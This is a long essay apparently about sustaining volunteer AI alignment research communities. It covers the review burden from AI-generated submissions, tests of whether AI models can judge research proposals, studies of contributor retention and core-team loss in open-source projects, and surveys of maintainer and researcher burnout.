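In Wikipedia's early years, even a bad contribution took some effort to write. Language models removed most of that effort in the 2020s, but reviewing a contribution still takes about as much work as before. In the example above, suppose that AI tools double the number of submissions and that none of the extra ones are acceptable. The maintainer now accepts one in six submissions instead of one in three, and spends 12 hours on review for each one accepted instead of six.

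The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had a similar problem. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about a fifth of that year's security reports appeared to be worthless AI output. Only about one report in 20 described a real flaw. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, and some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. If three people spend an hour each on every report, finding one real flaw takes about 60 hours of their combined time.

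Curl used to pay rewards for valid reports, which encouraged strangers to submit bad ones in the hope of being paid. The project ended the payments in January 2026. In April, Stenberg said there was less rubbish, but so many reports were arriving, many of them very good, that reading them took hours a day. Better AI models had improved the reports without reducing the maintainers' work.

On forums, moderators and readers review posts. LessWrong's moderators noticed a growing number of posts that seemed to be partly or entirely written by a language model, and the site adopted a policy that barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could have an AI help with research and writing, but were not to submit its output unedited or lightly edited.

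The moderators later tightened this. LessWrong introduced marked blocks in which authors can show AI-written text, and extended automatic rejection to established users as well as new ones. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing and rejects those above a threshold, which the moderators lowered after watching submissions for a few months. One moderator favored going further, arguing in the discussion on LessWrong that more than three quarters of users make a mistake if they let AI play a large part in their writing. In this moderator's view, people who post a statement implicitly vouch that it is worth reading, but this no longer holds when an AI wrote the text.

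When the software wrongly rejects a newcomer's first post, the newcomer also loses a chance to earn membership of the Alignment Forum. In the LessWrong post *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes looking through rejected posts to learn the rules and being surprised at how many the moderators had rejected as AI-written.

The share of such a filter's rejections that are mistakes depends on who is posting. Suppose it catches every AI-written post and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 80 of 100 posts by newcomers are AI-written, nearly all of its rejections will be correct. If only 5 of 100 posts by established users are AI-written, it will also reject about two human posts, so more than a quarter of its rejections will be mistakes. An established author probably knows whom to ask for a second look, but a newcomer who gets an automatic rejection is more likely to leave, as newcomers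 to Wikipedia did.

Without any filter, though, human newcomers also suffer, because readers who learn to skip long posts by unknown authors miss the good ones. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of that forum, which serves the effective altruism movement and overlaps with the alignment community, described wanting to give new users a chance but finding perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, many of them long and vaguely titled. Most of the posts that fit that description turned out to be AI-generated, and just reading the titles was tiring enough to make the reader want to leave.

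The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. According to the forum's July 2026 policy, this failed because people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The moderators had been checking posts with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and considered it remarkably accurate, so they decided to try labelling posts automatically by their Pangram score. Labels harm newcomers less than rejections do, but they save readers less time because readers must still decide whether to read each post.

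In November 2025, SocArXiv, an archive where social scientists share papers before formal review, stopped accepting new papers about AI, with case-by-case exceptions for some empirical work on AI in society. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), explained that the pause of about three months was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. The resulting *AI Policy* (2026) cites the limits of volunteer moderators' labor and continues the archive's move away from accepting almost everything. The pause covered tests of AI models and theories about the future of AI, so SocArXiv would probably have refused careful alignment papers along with worthless ones.

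These rules mostly help reviewers reject work without reading it closely. They work best when bad submissions look different from good ones, so they become less useful as AI writing improves. Detecting AI writing also doesn't show whether an idea is sound. A researcher with weak English may use AI to polish a valuable result, and people may write confused arguments without AI.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

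If AI can write submissions, it might also review them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Because the proposals were written by AI, the test is close to the problem that forum moderators face.

The researchers began with 93 human proposals from a fellowship at Anthropic, the AI company where two of the three authors work. They used a model to infer the question each proposal might have been answering, added some questions, and had the model write 135 new proposals in response. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then scored them from 1 to 5. Four people independently read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

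When one of the researchers preferred one of two proposals for the same question, others agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, hardly better than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, as Baig and colleagues report in the full paper. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The final test contained 92 pairs, drawn from confident judgments in which the two scores also differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on those pairs was 77%.

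Making the test took about 90 hours of expert time, or 40 minutes for each of the 135 proposals. For every 15 proposals, each of the four readers spent 90 minutes working alone and an hour in discussion. That comes to ten minutes per reader for each proposal, which is very little for a research plan, so part of the disagreement may reflect haste. In the discussions, some disagreements turned out to be about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

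The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. The researchers put the margin of error at about 10 percentage points either way, and no other model clearly beat chance. Luck could explain much of the top score, because if 19 people each tossed coins for 92 pairs, the luckiest would get about 60% right on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it also improved in a second version of the test, which suggests some real ability.

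Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance at judging these proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A test of 92 pairs is too small to detect slight differences between models, but it would probably have revealed a model that judged the proposals as well as the experts did.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the question closely, although they, like the human readers, were told not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals from different questions, which implies that it chose wrongly on most of the other 18 pairs. Better instructions might fix some of these errors.

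The comparison with humans was also slightly unequal. In the discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other while the models worked alone. A co-author of the study agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that the models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. An expert working alone might not have beaten Fable 5 by much, or at all, which makes one expert's opinion a poor basis for rejecting a proposal.

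Choosing between two proposals is a different task from screening a queue, so the following example is only a rough illustration. Suppose 30 submissions arrive, 10 of them good, and a program judges each one correctly 60% of the time. It would pass six good submissions and eight bad ones. The maintainer from the earlier example would then spend 28 hours reviewing to accept six contributions, or 4 hours and 40 minutes for each instead of six hours, but the project would lose four of the ten good submissions unread. At 77% accuracy, review would take a little over three hours for each accepted contribution, and the project would still lose about two of the ten.

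A community could use the program to put promising submissions first in the queue instead of rejecting any. But if more arrive than people can read, no one will read those at the bottom. Programs can also check for narrower faults that a reviewer can confirm quickly, such as missing data, code that does not run, or a reference that does not support the sentence citing it. A mistaken warning about one of these takes a reviewer a few minutes to dismiss.

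AI is improving quickly at research where experiments produce a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result by designing experiments and learning from them. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt from a pool of 24 human experts. Relative to that baseline, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An AI reviewer with that skill could rerun a volunteer's experiment and try variations, such as removing the bonus from the car dealer's instructions, without using any of the maintainer's ten hours.

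In *TasteVal*, though, the researchers had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. A reviewer of alignment research also has to decide whether the experiment measures deception at all and whether the answer would matter. The experts in *TASTE* often disagreed on questions like these. Faster experiments could even lengthen the queue for human review, because volunteers with the same AI tools could submit more results.

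## How contributors leave and which projects survive

Review depends on a few people who know a project well, and in a volunteer community any of them can stop without notice. Whether the community survives their departure depends on how fast members leave, how many people replace them, and how much of the departing members' knowledge the community retains.

### The arithmetic of membership

Suppose *a* people join a community each year and members leave at a constant rate *d*, so a community of *N* people loses *dN* a year. As the community grows, more people leave each year, until departures equal arrivals (*dN* = *a*) and membership settles at *a*/*d*. The share of any cohort still present after *t* years is e^(−*dt*), which falls to one half after ln 2/*d* years, or about 0.69/*d*.

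With 60 arrivals a year and a leaving rate of 0.5 per year, a community settles at 120 members. Half of each cohort leaves within 1.4 years, and only 8% remains after five. The community could double by halving the leaving rate or by attracting twice as many newcomers, but the second option would also double the training and review that newcomers need.

A constant departure rate describes newcomers poorly because most of them leave almost at once. Suppose instead that 48 of the 60 yearly arrivals leave after about a month, and the other 12 become regulars who leave at a rate of 0.1 per year. The number of regulars settles at 12/0.1, or 120, with about four short-term visitors present at any time. Both communities have the same number of arrivals and nearly the same size, but the current members of the second remember far more of its past.

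| | Everyone leaves at the same rate | Most newcomers leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per year | 60 | 60 |
| Members at any time | 120 | 124 |
| Today's members still present in five years | 10 | 73 |
| Members' combined years of experience | 240 | 1,200 |

The difference is especially important for research, where much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Suppose three members of each community try a way of training an AI to report the missing diamond, find that it fails, and write nothing down. If they leave independently, the chance that all three will be gone in five years is 77% in the first community and 6% among the regulars of the second.

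### How few people do most of the work

Real communities look more like the second example. *Do Good, Stay Longer?* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) examined 375 active open-source projects. In the median conventional project, 57% of contributors contributed only once.

The pattern is stronger in citizen science, where members of the public help with research tasks online. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied seven projects on Zooniverse, where volunteers classify images of galaxies or transcribe old ships' logbooks, among other tasks. In the first 180 days, 100,386 people gave 129,540 hours of work. On average across the projects, 73% of participants never came back for a second day, and they supplied 15% of the work. The most active 10% of participants supplied 79%.

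*Quantifying online citizen science* (Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues, 2023) found similar concentration on a larger scale, in data from more than 14 million accounts. The most active tenth did 69% to 79% of the work in the three projects it compared. Fewer than half of the people who had completed at least one task were still active a year later.

A galaxy classification project slows down somewhat when a heavy contributor leaves, but the finished classifications stay in the database and a newcomer can learn the task quickly. In a research community of 100 people with the same distribution of work, three of the ten busiest would account for about a quarter of the output. If those three left, the others would also lose whatever they knew about why earlier attempts had failed.

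A community can also rely on its veterans for years after recruitment weakens. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, had its largest number of active participants in 2000. Yet Strasser and colleagues found that the participants' combined years of experience stayed roughly constant until about 2013, because those who remained had been there longer. A research forum could similarly keep producing good work for a decade while running out of people to replace its veterans. Its members would notice sooner if they counted how many of last year's newcomers were still contributing.

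### Losing the core team

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble, named for the question of how many developers a truck would have to hit. Researchers usually estimate it from the log of changes. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) uses a program that scores each developer's authorship of each file. A developer's score rises when they create or change the file and falls when other people change it. The program then finds the smallest group of main authors that accounts for at least half of the files.

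Suppose a project has 100 files. Ana is the only main author of 40, Ben is the only main author of 25, and six other people cover the remaining 35. If Ana leaves, 40 files lose their main author. If Ben leaves too, the number rises to 65, more than half the files, so the truck factor is 2. Core-team loss occurs when everyone counted in the truck factor has left.

File authorship is an imperfect guide to who understands the code in a software project, since a careful reviewer may understand code that someone else wrote. Author lists are a worse guide in research because they rarely show who could explain, for example, why the team dropped its first definition of deception. A research group can make its own estimate by listing what it needs to know and asking who could explain each item to a stranger.

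Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was 1 in 57% of them and 2 in another 25%. In 315 projects (16%), the whole core team had left at least once. Of those, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new developer took on enough of the code to count as core.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo et al., 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found a much bleaker result. Nearly 90% had lost their core team, and only 27% of those had attracted a new core developer. Seventy percent of the first losses came within three years of the project's start.

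| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Selection | From the 500 most starred in each of six programming languages | At least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
| When a developer counts as gone | Last change came at least a year before the project's latest change | No changes for at least a year |
| Lost the core team | 16% | 89.65% |
| Survived the loss | 41% | 27% |

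Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, so the first sample consists of projects with large audiences. These projects have more potential successors, and companies are more likely to depend on them. A project with 20 stars may be useful to few people besides its author.

The definitions of leaving also differ. Suppose Ana writes a tool alone, stops in March 2016, and nobody touches it again. The project's latest change is Ana's own, so under the 2019 definition she never counts as gone. Under the 2024 definition, as Nourry and colleagues describe it, she counts as gone a year later and the project has lost its core team. This difference could affect many projects, because most have only one core developer. It also makes the 41% survival rate look better than it is, because the earlier study could register a loss only if someone was still making changes at least a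 year afterwards. It therefore left out projects that fell completely silent.

Neither paper shows how much of the gap comes from the samples and how much from the definitions. Both definitions also count some long breaks as departures. Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year cutoff and found that 18% of core developers had returned after more than a year of silence.

Most volunteer alignment projects are small and young, so the larger sample probably represents them better. About 63% of the projects in it lost their core team within three years, and most of those never got a new one. A research project that starts with one or two enthusiasts is likely to do about as badly or worse.

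### Who takes over

Avelino and colleagues found that when projects recovered from losing their core team, a single new core developer took over in 86% of cases, and in 64% this happened within a year of the loss. In just over half, everyone who took over had contributed to the project before the core team left.

The researchers also surveyed these new core developers, and 33 replied. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 17, was that they were using the software. One developer had struggled with bugs in a product that relied on the project and decided to fix them. Seven people cited lack of time as a barrier, and five cited trouble getting access to the main repository, sometimes because the previous maintainers were no longer around to grant it.

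Few readers of an alignment paper depend on it in this way, so a successor is more likely to come from the people who already worked on the project. A project with one active member has no colleague to take over when that person leaves. Access is easier to hand over, since a founder can give a second person the passwords to the chat server, the data and the compute account before leaving.

Users do not always take over a project when its developer leaves, even for software. An AI engineer interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) had relied on a deep-learning annotation tool until its developer graduated. Student projects start with a known date when their developers will leave, and so do alignment projects that begin during a fellowship.

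A project's age is a poor predictor of its survival. In the 2019 study, survivors had a median age of three years, compared with four for projects that failed to recover. Nourry and colleagues found that survivors were older, and suggested that older projects had had more time to gain users. Both findings could be true if small projects need years to find users while some popular old ones no longer need much work.

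### Dead or finished

A project without recent changes may have failed or may be finished. Avelino and colleagues read the introductory files of the 187 projects in their sample that never recovered. Only one file described its project as complete, and that project's maintainers still fixed bugs. But developers seldom use these files to announce that a project is finished. *MALTA* (2026), a paper on measuring the effects of abandoned software, cites a survey of developers who had formally archived their projects. Their most common reasons were that an alternative had replaced the project or that it had evolved into a successor, so in many cases the work had continued under another name.

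The number of projects counted as abandoned depends heavily on how long a project must be silent to qualify. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) applied several cutoffs to a collection of scientific software. All 18,030 projects with usable dates counted as abandoned with a one-month cutoff, compared with 8,010 at 36 months.

Trained students then examined 750 projects that had seemed abandoned but later showed new activity. For 52.5% of those with a codable history, the records did not show why work had stopped. Of the 308 with an identifiable cause, 156 had paused at a stable release or other milestone, 91 had lost a maintainer, and 29 had stopped when a paper or thesis was done. Since all the projects in the sample had resumed, these proportions may not hold for projects that stayed inactive.

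Many of the revivals were also brief. About 28% of the 750 projects had a sustained recovery, with more than 100 further changes and continuing work, while 32% recovered and then declined. In another 11.5%, the apparent revival was only automated changes or at most five changes. Sustained recoveries followed a median gap of three months, compared with six months for those that faded. A few months of inactivity is therefore weak evidence that a project has died, but a lasting return becomes less likely as the gap lengthens.

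Silence is even harder to interpret in research, because a study can end with its publication. The team behind the car-dealer experiment might publish the 100 conversations and move on because its work is finished. A better sign that a project is still active is whether anyone responds when a reader finds a mistake. If a stranger shows that ten of the 30 false answers came from a faulty script, someone has to check the claim, correct the count and tell the people who relied on it.

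Tools need longer commitments. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same collection, estimated average survival over a 15-year window, counting projects as abandoned after six months of inactivity. Code for a single publication lasted 3.9 years on average, and shared scientific infrastructure lasted 7.4. The risk of abandonment was lower for projects with more core authors and for those with more projects depending on them. It was slightly higher for projects with academic participants, possibly because students and postdoctoral researchers move on. By this pattern, a shared tool like the Evaluation Harness should outlast the code behind any one deception experiment.

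### Debian's maintainers

Debian shows that a volunteer project can survive the loss of many of its early members. Debian is an operating system assembled from thousands of existing free programs, which its maintainers package so that they install easily and work together. The maintainers do most of this in their spare time, and when researchers studied the project in the 2000s, nobody was paid to do it full-time.

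Robles, Gonzalez-Barahona and Michlmayr (2005), in *Evolution of Volunteer Participation in Libre Software Projects*, counted 216 individual maintainers in July 1998 and about 1,237 in December 2004. Almost six and a half years after the first count, 121 of the original 216 still had a package. From this they estimated that half of the original group would be gone after about 7.5 years.

That figure slightly overstates retention, because a maintainer's name can stay on a package long after the person has stopped working on it. *Volunteers in Large Libre Software Projects* (Michlmayr, Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona, 2008), by the same researchers, looked at who was uploading new versions. Only 187 of the 216 maintainers had been active in mid-1998, and half of those had stopped by the summer of 2004, a half-life of a little under 6.5 years. For other cohorts, the half-life was between 6.25 and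 7.5 years.

A half-life of 6.5 years corresponds to a leaving rate of about 0.11 a year, close to that of the regulars in the earlier example. This rate covers only people who had already become maintainers, not those who lost interest while learning how to make a package. From 2001 onwards, about 550 people uploaded packages in any three-month period, so at that rate Debian needed about 60 new long-term developers a year to replace those who left. Debian stopped admitting new developers for several months at the end of 1999, but this had no significant effect on its overall growth.

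Some of the departing maintainers' work was lost. By June 2005, people who had left since Debian's 1998 release had orphaned 385 of the 1,101 packages in that release ("orphaned" is Debian's term for packages without a maintainer). Other people had adopted 253 of these, about two thirds. The remaining 132 were missing from the 2005 release, and packages that drop out this way seldom return.

Debian's members also began to share responsibility for packages. In 1998 the only team listed as a maintainer was the quality-assurance group, which looks after orphaned packages. By December 2004, other teams maintained 405 packages, so when one member left, others who knew those packages remained.

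Adoption was easier because each package is a separate job of modest size, and the new maintainer gets the source code, a written policy on how packages must behave, and users who report problems. Someone who takes over a line of alignment research may get three forum posts and a half-finished draft. The posts describe the idea that looked best, but not the dozen others that the former researcher may have spent most of a year ruling out. *Invisible Labor* (2025), an interview study of why long-term contributors leave open-source projects, describes the same problem in software, where departing contributors can take essential knowledge with them and their successors have to relearn it.

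A research community would therefore probably rescue less than two thirds of its orphaned work unless it kept much better notes than most researchers do. AI has made such notes more useful, because a model can read several years of chat logs and answer a newcomer's questions about them, but it can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Unpaid researchers also get little recognition for writing up a failure, and doing so takes up evening hours they could spend on research.

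### What predicts staying

Apart from research on pay, much of the recent evidence on who stays concerns a newcomer's first few months. In *Same Project, Different Start*, Ouf and Guizani (2026) followed 4,002 newcomers to 330 open-source projects who had each made at least three changes. Half had joined through an organized event, and the other half had joined the same projects on their own. Some of these events pair newcomers with a mentor for about three months, while others encourage many small contributions within a month or two.

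People who came through events stayed for a median of 8.2 months, compared with 4.8 months for the others. This comparison probably makes the events look better at retaining people than they were. The researchers matched people by how many changes they made, but staying longer is one way to make more changes. They also excluded independent newcomers who were active during the event periods. Someone who contributes for several years is likely to be active in at least one of those periods, so this exclusion would tend to remove long-term contributors from the comparison group.

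The pattern of early work may be more useful to a maintainer. Newcomers who were active steadily, or on and off, throughout their first 12 weeks stayed for a median of 13 to 14 months, while those who began with a burst and then faded stayed for a median of eight. A maintainer with little time for training might therefore do better to train someone who contributes every other week than someone who makes five submissions in the first weekend.

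Mentored newcomers were the most likely to work steadily, and 14% of them became core contributors, against 10.6% of those from events without mentors. Yet their median stay was only 5.9 months, compared with 9.8 for people who came through the other events and continued afterwards. Ouf and Guizani suspect that some mentees depended on the programme's structure and drifted away when it ended. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, since the 9.8-month figure leaves out everyone who quit when the event ended. Still, alignment fellowships have the same weakness, because a fellow may lose their mentor, stipend and deadline all at once after ten weeks.

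A shared cause may help people stay. In the study of 375 projects, Ouf and colleagues compared conventional software with projects that had a social purpose, such as helping health workers track disease outbreaks. In the median social-purpose project, 25% of contributors stopped after one contribution, compared with 57% in the median conventional project. The share of contributors with company email addresses was similar in both groups, so company staffing doesn't explain the difference. But the social-purpose projects came from two curated registries, while the conventional projects all had at least 500 stars, and popular projects may attract more people who fix one thing and leave. Many alignment volunteers also believe strongly in their cause, which is some reason to expect them to stay longer than contributors to ordinary software, though the difference is probably smaller than these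 figures suggest.

The same researchers tried to predict which newcomers would become core contributors from their first 90 days. The strongest predictors were how much code they changed and how many files they worked on. Given one future core contributor and one other newcomer, the best model would rank the future core contributor higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A maintainer could use the model to help decide whom to encourage, but it isn't accurate enough to justify ignoring anyone.

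Among people who became core contributors, those who started slowly and worked more intensively later took a median of 21 weeks to get there, compared with 51 to 60 for those who started with a burst of activity. Ouf and colleagues think the slow starters were learning how the project worked before they attempted major changes. In conceptual alignment research, this learning may take months and leave no public trace, because a newcomer has to read the earlier arguments and work out why the obvious answers fail. A community that chooses whom to mentor by their first few weeks of posts would miss some of the people most likely to replace its core contributors.

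## Burnout among maintainers and independent researchers

Some people leave a volunteer project because they have found a new job or hobby. Others still care about the project but can no longer face its inbox, and they may be burned out. *What you need to know about burnout in open source communities* reports that the International Classification of Diseases attributes burnout to "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed." The classification describes three signs: exhaustion, cynicism or mental distance from the work, and a sense of no longer doing it well.

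From the outside, burnout looks much like a lack of time or interest. Suppose three maintainers stop answering bug reports. Maya has a new baby and no free evenings. Tom now prefers another project. Lena has the time and wants the project to do well, but she dreads every message and has begun to resent the people who send them. Only Lena is burned out. Maya would come back if she had more free evenings, but Lena might spend them answering more messages and get worse. A lack of time can also lead to burnout, so Maya may end up like Lena if she tries to keep up for a year.

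Estimates of burnout depend heavily on how researchers define and measure it, a psychologist warns in an article about Australian doctors (Auld, 2026). Surveys of maintainers usually let respondents decide what the word means, so their results are hard to compare with each other or with those for other jobs.

### The Tidelift surveys

The most widely quoted figures about maintainers come from Tidelift, a company that sold businesses support for open-source software and paid part of the revenue to the software's maintainers. Tidelift therefore had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers need pay. It recruited respondents for its 2023 report through its own email lists and social media, which probably overrepresented people who wanted pay.

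That report, Tidelift (2023), covers 339 maintainers surveyed in late 2022. Sixty percent described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, 22% had quit maintaining a project, and another 36% had considered quitting. In the next survey, of 437 maintainers in 2024, the figures were 60%, 22% and 38% (Lippert, *Many open source maintainers quit*). In the first survey, in 2021, 59% of nearly 400 respondents had quit or considered quitting (Grams 2021, *Finding #5*).

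The share of unpaid maintainers roughly matches the result of a 2020 survey of open-source contributors by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, which found that about half were unpaid, as Ramaswami (2023) notes in *Open source maintainers*. But people use "unpaid" loosely. In Tidelift's 2023 report, a fifth of self-described unpaid hobbyists had some income from their projects, and only 46% of all respondents said they received nothing.

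Tidelift's question about quitting concerned a single project. More than 80% of respondents maintained at least two, so someone who dropped one project out of ten counted as having quit. Later accounts often overlook this. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, for example, says that 60% of maintainers had considered leaving entirely. But Tidelift included only people who still maintained at least one project, so its surveys can't show how often maintainers burn out and leave open source altogether.

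The 2023 report's 44% figure for burnout is also easy to misread. Tidelift asked for reasons only from people who had quit or considered quitting, who made up 58% of those answering, so burnout was a reason for about a quarter of all respondents (44% of 58%). *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* lists the 44% next to two figures for all maintainers, as though it also applied to all of them. The report's chart of reasons obscures the difference because it gives a base of 265, the number who answered the earlier question about quitting. Only 153 people answered the question about reasons, almost exactly 58% of 265.

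Burnout may not have been the main reason even for that quarter. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 54% cited other priorities in life and work, while 51% said they had lost interest. In the 2021 survey, about 30% of all respondents cited burnout, which was half of those who had quit or considered quitting. With samples this small, the drop from 50% to 44% could easily be due to chance.

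### How a popular project exhausts its maintainer

In *Burnout in Open Source* (2025), the psychologist Miranda Heath tried to explain why maintainers burn out. She reviewed academic research, analyzed 57 blog posts, talks and other community documents, and spoke to seven developers, some who had burned out and some who had avoided it. The software company Sentry funded the work through its Open Source Pledge, a scheme in which companies promise to pay maintainers.

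Heath identified six factors in burnout: difficulty getting paid, the workload, unrewarding maintenance work, abusive behavior in the community, an excessive sense of responsibility, and pressure to prove oneself. Many of them get worse when a project succeeds.

Requests from users can quickly outgrow the time a maintainer has. Suppose a tool has one maintainer and 1,000 users, one user in 500 asks for something each month, and each request takes 20 minutes. The maintainer spends 40 minutes a month on requests. If the tool grows to 50,000 users, requests take 33 hours a month. A volunteer with four free hours a week has only about 17 hours a month, and time spent on requests leaves less for writing code.

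The programmer Kenneth Reitz (2017) described something similar after his Requests library, which Python programs use to fetch data from the web, became very popular. His drive to start new projects fell as the burden of supporting existing ones grew. Another developer, Marc Grabanski, said he got thousands of emails, some from strangers who told him their whole life story before asking for the one feature they needed.

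Many maintainers also have full-time jobs. Heath calls this a double shift, and a maintainer may be slow to recognize it because the project began as a hobby. EleutherAI has said that doing research alongside a full-time job was unsustainable.

Heath found that maintainers tended to be very conscientious and felt guilty about leaving messages unanswered. If three people share a project, the one who feels guiltiest will probably answer the most messages. But in Tidelift's 2024 survey, 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones, according to Grams in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Grams cautions that the cause is unclear, since larger projects may attract both money and helpers.

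Overwork also makes it harder to find help. One maintainer quoted by Grams in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* was too busy even to look for co-maintainers. In a 2026 talk, Heath said the problem can spiral because exhausted people lose their temper more easily, rudeness drives newcomers away, and those who remain have more to do. She added that AI coding tools can make maintenance duller, because they do the creative part and leave people to hunt for errors in code that looks competent.

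A study like Heath's can show how burnout happens but not how often, or which of the six factors matters most. People who write about burnout are more likely than others to have had it, and she had no comparison group of maintainers who were coping well with the same workload. Most of her material came from white men, and she thought people from marginalized groups probably face additional pressures.

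Her report recommended paying maintainers reliably, encouraging users to treat them with respect, bringing in more contributors, and lobbying on maintainers' behalf. She also warned that pay could make burnout worse if it left maintainers answering to a funder, because people with little control over their work are more likely to burn out. By October 2026, Heath (2026) also recommended that projects spread maintenance among more people, and was studying where AI coding adds to burnout and where it might relieve it.

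### Independent alignment researchers

Independent alignment researchers complain more often of getting no response at all than of getting too many requests from users. They have no manager to tell them whether a line of research is worth another month, and their next grant may not come. The evidence on these strains is mostly personal accounts and one small survey.

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), rmoehn, a programmer in southern Japan, recounts spending four years trying to become an alignment researcher. They worked part-time, received nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and were then turned down by two grant funds. AI Safety Camp accepted them in 2020 and chose their proposal for one of its teams, but rmoehn could not find money to live on during the programme. For family reasons, they did not want to move to a research hub, so they had few chances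 to meet people who might vouch for them.

Research also left rmoehn "full of doubt" about whether their work was useful, whereas when they wrote software, they could tell whether it worked. They thought they had jumped between topics too often to build skills or relationships in any one area. The account describes rejection, doubt and a wish to do something more enjoyable, but does not mention burnout. rmoehn left research but later coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp.

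Other researchers recommend working independently. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* was written by one who set their own research agenda and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took about a day to write, and a decision usually came within a month. Researchers who already have a record that funders like probably have a much easier time than first-time applicants. In a reply to the post, one reader warned newcomers that even good ideas might attract little interest on the Alignment Forum, and advised them not to tie their self-worth to it.

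Another researcher tried independent work for two months on a grant and called it fantastic and hard. They could work on whatever they found most interesting, but had to decide alone when to change direction and whether to take a day off. They wanted to continue, but their next grant application failed, so they signed up to deliver food while waiting for answers from other funders.

These are anecdotes from people with the time and confidence to write about their careers in public. They leave out people who could never afford to experiment with a month without pay, and probably also those who gave up after six unanswered posts. They also contain little about unpaid volunteers who fit research around a job.

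The survey, run by Spencer Greenberg's team, covers a broader group of people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and related causes. Greenberg, who runs a website of psychological tools, described it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers. The typical respondent was between 25 and 45 and had worked in the field for less than ten years.

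| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their productivity | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. The 59% figure for burnout covers anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. It isn't comparable to the quarter of Tidelift's respondents who gave burnout as a reason for quitting or considering quitting, because the surveys asked different questions. With 80 respondents, the figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and people who were struggling may have been more willing to take part. The published results don't separate independent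 researchers from employees, so they can't show whether working alone makes the strain worse.

### High stakes or insecure work

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had spoken to therapists whose clients work on existential risks. The therapists described people who lived in a low-grade state of emergency and compulsively checked the news because they felt there was no time to slow down. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within a decade can always find a reason to keep working, even on weekends. Conscientious maintainers have a similar problem, although they can at least see how many bug reports are left.

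The belief also makes some standard advice less useful. A therapist may ask an anxious person to weigh the evidence for and against a feared event, since many fears weaken when examined. Greenberg pointed out that people who work on AI risk have usually already done this and concluded that the danger is real. He thought it more useful to remember that people need rest to do good work, much as athletes do not train at full effort every day. He also acknowledged that the same beliefs can give people a sense of purpose and connect them to a community. Appealing to the stakes may therefore help a community recruit volunteers but also make it harder for them to rest.

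Zsolt Kelly Bene doubts that the stakes explain most of the distress. In comments on Greenberg's survey, Bene compared its results with studies of early-career academics, who report similar problems. In an international *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered cutting back or leaving. Long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status could produce much of the strain in both groups. Bene also noted that people may prefer an explanation that makes their own work sound exceptionally important.

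Another commenter objected that AI safety is comparatively well funded and doesn't have academia's shortage of secure jobs, so similar distress would suggest that the subject itself is harder to bear. Bene replied that many people in AI safety move from one temporary position to another. In a dataset of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. MATS traced 18 people from one cohort five months after their extended funding ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, about three had jobs at established organizations, and about three were unemployed.

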